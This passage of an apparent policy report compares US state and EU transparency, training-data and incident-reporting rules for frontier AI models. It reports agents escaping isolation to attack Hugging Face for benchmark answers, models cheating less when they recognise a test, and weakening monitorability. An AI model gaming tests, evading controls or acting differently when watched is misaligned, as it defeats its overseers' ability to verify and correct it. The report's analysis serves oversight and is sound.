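Outside researchers can point out gaps in a public card but cannot fill them, because the company has no duty to answer. The AI Office can see far more, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has understood what it received. The Office's capacity was already a concern when the Code appeared in July 2025, and the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people.

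### Testing one card against both standards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) shows how far a long public document goes towards meeting each standard. Its outside evaluators included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior. The table compares the card's contents list, with page numbers, with the two sets of requirements.

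| Requirement | Where the card's contents list places it |
|---|---|
| **State law: seven facts** | |
| Website and release date | OpenAI's name and the card's date are on the first page |
| Contact, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions | No chapter title among the first ten |
| **State law: four summaries** | |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | "Preparedness", from page 71; tests of alignment, including deception and disobedience, from page 20 |
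| Outside evaluators | UK AISI from pages 41 and 70; Apollo Research on page 43 |
| Other steps under the framework | "Preparedness" |
| **EU Model Report** | |
| Architecture, training method and data | "Model Data and Training", pages 6 to 7 |
| Reasons for judging the risk acceptable | No chapter title; the nearest is a "Safety Overview" of about two pages |
| Evaluation methods and results | Most of the card |
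| Plans for the next six months | No chapter title |

SB 53 does not require headings, so one sentence anywhere in the card would be enough for each of the seven facts. But the legislature wrote this short list for ordinary readers, and it is much harder to use when the facts are scattered across more than 70 pages.

The card is strongest on tests of the model's behavior. It describes how OpenAI tested whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users about its coding, communicates with other agents when it should not, and evades monitoring. These tests are relevant to the risk that a model escapes human control, which is part of the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The card also covers health advice, hallucinations and users under 18, though the state laws do not require it to.

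It devotes much less space to how OpenAI made the model. The section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, so it is unlikely to be much longer than a page. This is not unique to OpenAI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A signatory would have to give the AI Office at least a high-level description of the architecture, data and method.

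Outside evaluators also get little space. Apollo's section, on page 43, is less than a page long. That is enough to describe the "extent" of Apollo's involvement, which is all that California requires, but hardly enough to explain its methods and reservations.

An evaluator's own report can include details that such a summary might omit. The nonprofit SecureBio tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It told OpenAI that an early variant rarely refused requests in one biology test when the separate filtering system was off. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request on that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, and published its findings on 2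 December.

A company could meet California's requirement by writing that SecureBio had tested the model, without telling the public that the testing had exposed a weakness or that the company had corrected it. Under the Code, the AI Office should receive the evaluator's report itself if one is available and confidentiality permits.

### Models in use inside the company

Before releasing a new model, a developer may use it for months to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. The experimental OpenAI models whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on them.

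For this period, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries go through a separate channel that appears to be confidential. They are due every three months unless the developer informs the agency in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The section does not require the agency's approval.

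Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally from then on, and releases it in August. On the default schedule, Cal OES might receive summaries at the end of March and June. The public would have no right to any risk information about the model until August, and would never gain that right if the company didn't release it.

Because the statute uses the words "any assessment", a developer that made none during a quarter would seem to have nothing to send. A developer that never made one would probably be breaking its own rules, since its framework must explain how it assesses the risk of internal use. But the statute sets no schedule for assessments and does not require one before staff start using a model.

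Some companies voluntarily publish information about internal use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section of less than a page on internal deployment and one of about five pages on forecasting misbehavior by simulating how staff use the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has an internal-deployment section. Such sections are useful, but companies publish them at release, when the period they describe is largely over.

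New York's and Illinois's versions of the duty do not apply until 2027. New York's new office might eventually use its rule-making power to define the schedule or contents more precisely. A developer active in all three states may be able to reuse much of the text, but it will have to send it to three authorities.

In the EU, the duty to assess risk begins well before release. The Code commits signatories to run the lighter tests set out in their frameworks during development, and to look more closely if the results are worrying. The AI Office can also learn about a model from the provider's compute notice, and have the company's framework, long before release. But the Model Report, which contains the results, is due only when the model goes on the market.

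The AI Office can still learn something about unreleased models from reports on released ones. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the techniques the company intends to use over the next six months and how future models may differ in abilities and behavior. This gives European officials general advance notice, which no state law clearly provides.

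A systemic-risk model that a company never released would be a harder case. The company could not rely on the AI Act's exception for internal use, but the Code ties the Model Report to the date a model goes on the market, and this model would have no such date.

### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. This arrangement is a good test of how the laws treat access that falls between purely internal use and general release.

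In California, whether giving outside organizations access to a model requires a transparency report depends on their purpose. Organizations that search their own systems for flaws are using the model, even if they also send Anthropic feedback on its performance, so a report was due by the time the release began. SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra was for evaluation and did not require one. The Act contains no test for a recipient's "primary purpose", so a company could describe a mixed program in whichever way suited it.

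Under the Code, the location of the recipients matters more. A developer would apparently have to submit a Model Report if it had even one commercial customer in the EU. If every recipient were American, the AI Office could not yet require the report, even though companies whose products Europeans use were already using the model.

Anthropic has since made the two-track release routine. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By November, organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

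The risk figure for the restricted version is more informative to readers because it shows what the model can do if the extra safeguards fail. SB 53 requires summaries for each frontier model but does not clearly require a developer to separate two configurations of the same model. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the versions differ in safeguards and systemic risks.

### Models that recognize a test

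Both kinds of report rely on tests, and a test of behavior is a good guide only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Signs of it may appear in a model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in the transcripts of its automated behavior tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

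Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, but as cheema points out, its card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. Readers learn that the awareness mattered in a large share of the tests, but not whether it made the model look safer or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. The test environment tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating in that environment by a factor of almost five. The work took a couple of days,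 the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

One possible remedy is to monitor models closely after release, when they are doing real work, but that is also becoming more difficult. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

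Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but its reasoning is sound. If a model can hide its suspicion that it is being tested, an evaluator who sees only its answers cannot correct for that suspicion.

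A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do so, even if it detected that it was being tested. Good behavior and failure are weaker evidence, because a model that detected the test might have behaved well or held back for that reason. The reassuring findings in a risk report therefore need the most checking.

The Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations (how well they predict behavior elsewhere) and so weaken its case that the risks are acceptable. Convincing evidence that a model behaves well mainly when it recognizes a test could trigger this requirement. SB 53 has no comparable trigger, and it allows a developer to summarize its results without mentioning evaluation awareness, as long as the omission does not make the summary materially misleading.

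## Technical documentation and training-data summaries

Risk reports record how a model performed in tests. The EU also requires providers to document how they built the model and what they trained it on. Article 53 of the AI Act imposes four such duties on providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not require transparency reports to cover training data or compute, but a separate state statute, AB 2013, requires some disclosure about training data.

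### The four duties in Article 53

A provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the article, the documentation must cover the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists some of the minimum contents, including the computing resources and time used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

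The required documentation depends on the model's size and risk profile, and the second part of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* applies only to systemic-risk models. Providers of these models must also describe in detail how they evaluated them, including the results, criteria, metrics, and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must describe adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together. Much of this overlaps with the Model Report under the Code of Practice, but the annex also binds providers that did not sign the Code.

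Companies that build products on the model are entitled to a separate set of information, which must be enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The list in *Annex XII* includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the systems it can be integrated into, the acceptable-use policies, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. For example, a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on a closed model must document its own system for regulators, and it depends on the model's developer for some of the information it needs.

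The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Article 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the policy to identify and respect these reservations, including with state-of-the-art technology. Website owners often express them in robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated crawlers should not visit. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

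The fourth duty is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. It is the only one of the four that requires disclosure to the public.

### Who sees what in the Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter of the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a *Model Documentation Form*, where signatories can compile the information for authorities and other companies in one place. Each entry has boxes showing who may receive it. The table gives the main entries.

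| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, general architecture, intended uses, acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
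| Training time | Elapsed days and hardware days | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and origin of data; how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained data and screened it for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware, software and technical means needed for integration | No | No | Yes |
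| How the information is supplied | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Without a request |

If a model was trained with 2.4×10^25 operations, the AI Office could obtain that figure, a national authority would see only the order of magnitude (10^25), and a company building on the model would learn nothing about the training compute. The national authority could not distinguish this model from one trained with three times as much compute.

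Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may ask only for the entries strictly necessary for their current tasks. National authorities will mostly need the form when one company has built a high-risk system, such as the bank's credit-scoring tool, on another company's model. A provider could therefore keep a complete form for years without any official reading it, but a signatory must send its Model Report to the AI Office without being asked.

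Many of the form's answers will be short, with a recommended length of 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the main stages of training. The form has no entry for the results of capability or safety tests, although Article 53 requires the documentation to include evaluation results. For a signatory's systemic-risk models, those results go in the Model Report.

### The template for the public summary

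The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is mainly for people with rights to protect, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. The Commission also hopes it will help researchers study a model's limitations. The provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever it publicly distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market.

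The amount of detail depends on the source of the data:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to each large dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content, such as text or images. It can describe smaller ones in general terms.
- **Web pages it crawled itself.** The provider must name its crawlers, describe their behavior, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
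- **Licensed data.** The provider states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for which types of content. It need not name the licensors.
- **Other private datasets.** It must list the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise describe them generally.
- **User data.** It states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products.
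- **Synthetic data.** It names any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs it used, and gives information about other models that it used for this purpose.

Suppose a developer used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens. It would have to name any dataset larger than 300 billion tokens, so if it had used 40 datasets of 250 billion tokens each, it would not have to name any of them. If it had also crawled a million domains, it would have to list 100,000 of them, but not the pages or works it copied from those sites.

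The domain list also omits sites whose content the developer got from someone else's crawl. The template treats Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a public dataset, so a developer can name the archive without listing the sites in it.

The size bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Knowing that a model falls in the top band would therefore be little help to an outsider estimating training compute from parameters and tokens. To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose broad bands and does not require the exact mix of sources.

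If a provider trains its model further on data that requires changing the training-data summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a model was trained on a particular book or picture.

### California's training-data law

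AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. Unlike SB 53, it has no compute threshold, so it covers many models well below the frontier. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must describe where the data came from, when it was collected, whether collection continues, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information.

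*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. The summary California requires might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The EU template requires a list of the main domains, which might include the site where she posted the drawing.

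xAI sued California's Attorney General in late 2025 to stop him from enforcing the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis published by an association of privacy professionals, says the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Its Fifth Amendment argument is that compulsory disclosure would take its trade secrets.

In March 2026 a federal district court refused to block enforcement of California's AI training data law while xAI's lawsuit continues. The court accepted that xAI had standing to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But to succeed on its takings claim, xAI had to show that the law would force it to disclose actual trade secrets. The court found its case too abstract and criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as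 Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. A developer with more specific evidence could do better.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. California argues that the law serves an important governmental interest in transparency to the public (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the brief). The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the refusal of a temporary block, so even a win for xAI might not settle whether the statute is constitutional.

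### What developers have published in Europe

Compliance with the EU's training-data summary requirement began late. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the requirement took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, reports that both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data in the models' cards.

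*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, and the one for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so the prospect of fines probably did more to prompt publication than the duty itself.

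To grade a summary, Blankvoort and colleagues check it against up to 242 criteria and score each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They give important entries more weight. The resulting grade for transparency reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while the grade for usefulness reflects whether readers can find and understand it. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin applies the method in a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now covers 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. These are some of its grades:

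| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

A low grade does not prove a violation, because the method treats the template's optional fields as mandatory. The method also ignores fields that do not apply, which helps Bria AI, an image-model company that uses only licensed data. The company's summary for Bria 3.2 received a B+ and an A, partly because the template calls for little information about licensed data.

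OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows why a frontier developer's summary can be complete in form and still score poorly. It was on time, dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI filled in nearly every field over seven pages and ticked the largest size band for text, images, audio and video.

OpenAI's answers are much less specific than the template's questions. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, but does not say which of the archive's periodic releases it used. On licensing agreements, OpenAI added a third box, "other", to the template's "yes" and "no", and ticked that. It reports collecting crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but does not explain how. It does name its crawler, GPTBot, which website owners need to know if they want to block it.

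The most serious omission is the list of domains. OpenAI supplied one sentence naming categories of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The template requires the names of domains and gives "example.com" as the format, so OpenAI's answer does not appear to comply. In its defence, the company could point out that the Commission's notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form".

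On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab reported that it had found 39 summaries and that no provider, including OpenAI, had named the specific websites it crawled. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also criticizes phrases such as Microsoft's "may use", which do not tell readers whether the company filtered the data for that model. Some summaries were so hard to find that the lab came across them almost by accident. Anthropic and Mistral did better than Google in one respect: they published separate summaries for models in the same family, which often revealed differences between the models.

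Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures a wider range of disclosures, most of them voluntary. It scores 13 developers on what each discloses about its main model, giving one point for each of 100 indicators satisfied. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

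The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that major companies want to avoid ranking embarrassingly low but have little reason to be highly transparent. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

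The lower average is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI. The researchers also finished scoring before October 2025, so the scores do not reflect AB 2013 or the EU summaries published in 2026. Those summaries have added some information about data but almost nothing about compute, which goes only to officials under the EU's form.

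### What the information can do for safety

Training compute is the most useful of these figures for safety regulators, because it largely determines which models the strictest rules cover. The AI Office can also use the form to check a provider's arithmetic. Suppose a provider reported 9×10^24 operations, just below the presumption of systemic risk, and 400,000 days of work by Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a common level of precision, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The total would be about

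400,000 × 86,400 seconds × 4×10^14 = 1.4×10^25 operations,

which is above the threshold. The discrepancy might have an innocent explanation, such as inefficient use of the chips, but officials would have a specific question to ask. Outsiders cannot make this check for a closed model, and neither can a national authority that sees only a range for the training time.

The entries on synthetic data can help reveal distillation. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources for GPT-6 Astra, along with third-party models that it does not name. A complete entry might explain why a small model is unexpectedly capable.

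None of this reveals much about how a model could be misused. Two models with the same compute and almost identical summaries could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a pathogen, because of differences in later training or safeguards. Even the data entries miss an obvious safety measure, which is to exclude papers on making viruses more transmissible. Those papers are generally legal, and the template's section on filtering covers only illegal content. The Model Documentation Form asks more broadly about "unsuitable" sources, but its examples are illegal content, intimate images shared without consent and unlawful use of personal data.

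Better information about training data would also make risk reports easier to interpret. If the training data included questions from a dangerous-capability test, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. The index found that developers report little about this overlap. The EU's public template does not cover it, and to look for test questions in Common Crawl, a researcher would first need to know which release the developer had used.

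## Reporting incidents to governments

Developers write risk reports and technical documentation mostly before anything has gone wrong. All four laws also require them to notify a public authority after an event that meets the law's definition of an incident. The three states use the same narrow definition. When AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California concluded that its law had not required a report.

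### The four critical safety incidents

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (removal) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
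- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the item on deception applies without actual harm. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell Cal OES, even though the thieves could run the model without its safeguards. The company also would not have to report an escaped model that destroyed $200 million worth of a bank's records but hurt nobody.

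The statute does not settle how much harm must occur for an incident to fall under the item on catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so the natural reading is that the harm must reach that scale. But suppose terrorists used a model's help to make a pathogen that could have killed thousands and it killed three. One could argue that those deaths resulted from a catastrophic risk.

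Under the item on deception, a model that hid its actions from its developer's monitors during ordinary coding work might qualify, but the same behavior in a test designed to provoke it would not. The developer must also judge whether the behavior shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law provides no way to measure. The law also does not define "loss of control".

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in the state's Labor Code, defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. The definition covers foundation models of any size and includes tampering with or theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss, as well as injury. This mainly affects which employees qualify for protection, because the chapter protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not expand what a company must report. A security engineer who guards against costly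 thefts of weights could be protected as a whistleblower even if the company had no duty to report the theft itself.

### Deadlines in the three states

A report to Cal OES must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It does not have to explain the cause or the developer's response. Members of the public can use the same channel, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

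New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois Act adopt California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. They differ on when incidents must be reported and to whom.

| State | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | State's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Cal OES | From 1 January 2027 |
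| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | By 1 January 2029 |

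All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority does not have to be the office that receives ordinary incident reports.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline came out of negotiations over the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislative leaders got both changed before she signed.

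The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. Suppose a developer notices on 1 March 2027 that an agent has escaped its control. On 4 March a hospital tells the company that an intrusion, apparently by that agent, has injured a patient, and on 20 March the company's engineers confirm the link. If nobody is still in danger, the company would have to report to New York and Illinois by 7 March. In California, it could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due by 4 April, four weeks after the deadline in the other two states.

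All three states allow a developer that learns more after filing to send an amended report, but none requires it. An official could therefore receive only a paragraph about an incident unless the office asked for more.

The annual reports in the table will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents each state has reviewed. Individual reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the annual reports may be all the public sees. Cal OES's first report is due from 1 January 2027 and will go to the legislature and the governor. Only a few companies train frontier models, so Cal OES may find it hard to publish much more than totals without revealing which company was involved. New York and Illinois will also use their annual reports to recommend changes to their laws.

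Each state's law also allows developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would then require developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time as they send them to federal officials. California and Illinois have no such condition, so a developer could comply with their laws without reporting incidents directly to either state.

### Serious incidents in the EU

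The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to even one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of systemic-risk models must report such incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days.

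The safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not name.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of weights by an outsider or by the model itself | 5 days |
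| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even without proof that the model caused the harm, if it suspects this is reasonably likely. It has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. One plausible reason is that an attack can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take time to work out whether a chatbot's answers contributed to someone's death.

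In the initial report, a signatory gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the material that shows the model's role. It also says what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends the authorities do. If it does not yet know something on this list, it must record what is missing.

Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. The updates add a root-cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They also add related patterns from the company's monitoring, including data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm where possible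 and to reduce the risk of a repeat.

A company that became aware of a serious breach on 1 June and reported it on 6 June would have to send its first update by 4 July. If it completed its corrective measures on 1 August, its final report would be due by 30 September.

Signatories also commit to looking for incidents by checking sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and business customers how to report one. This matters for closed models because much of the harm may occur inside a customer's product, where the developer cannot see it. Under a recital in the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state laws have no such statement, though New York's preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

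### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but there were no reported injuries. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

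SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes this attack on almost every count, although most people would call it a serious loss of control over an AI system. The items on weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. The attack did resemble two of the situations in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

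OpenAI's position is less secure on the remaining ground for reporting, which is deception. The agents certainly got around its controls. They did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those. But a model can get around controls without deceiving anyone, and the attack would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. There are reasonable arguments both for and against requiring a report.

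California apparently accepted the argument against, since the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to amend SB 53, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the threshold.

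Even the whistleblower chapter's wider definition would probably not have covered the attack. It adds property damage only to the item on model weights, and Hugging Face said no customer-facing models were affected.

New York's and Illinois's laws would have produced much the same result had they been in force, because their 72-hour deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents. But their lower standard of certainty could make some difference to the item on deception. A developer would have to report as soon as the facts supported a reasonable belief that its model had deceived it in the way the definition requires, even if it was not yet sure.

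The EU's Code fits the event much better. A signatory's models carried out a cyberattack on another company, and "serious" seems a fair description of an intrusion by hundreds of agents. OpenAI would have had five days after learning of its models' role to send an initial report.

The AI Act itself less clearly requires a report. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these models were experimental. The Code's commitment covers a model's "entire" lifecycle, including development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm to property or another listed harm, and access to five datasets may not be enough. In any case, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the attack.

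### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The attack was one of many times OpenAI lost control of its agents. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that the company acknowledged to state investigators that more than 80 such incidents had occurred during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misaligned activity, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, which gives his claim some support. But the claim does not explain why the public figure was about a third of the figure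 given to investigators.

The two counts may sound worse than they are. Without a legal definition of loss of control, OpenAI had to decide for itself which events to include, and the term could cover both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that attacked another company. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

The figures do show that California's reporting rules contributed little to what the state learned. It learned of the larger number through an investigation that followed a widely publicized attack. If the attack had not happened, or had gone unnoticed, Cal OES might still be unaware of any cases.

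### Proposals to widen the definitions

OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August 2026, about a month after the attack became public. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

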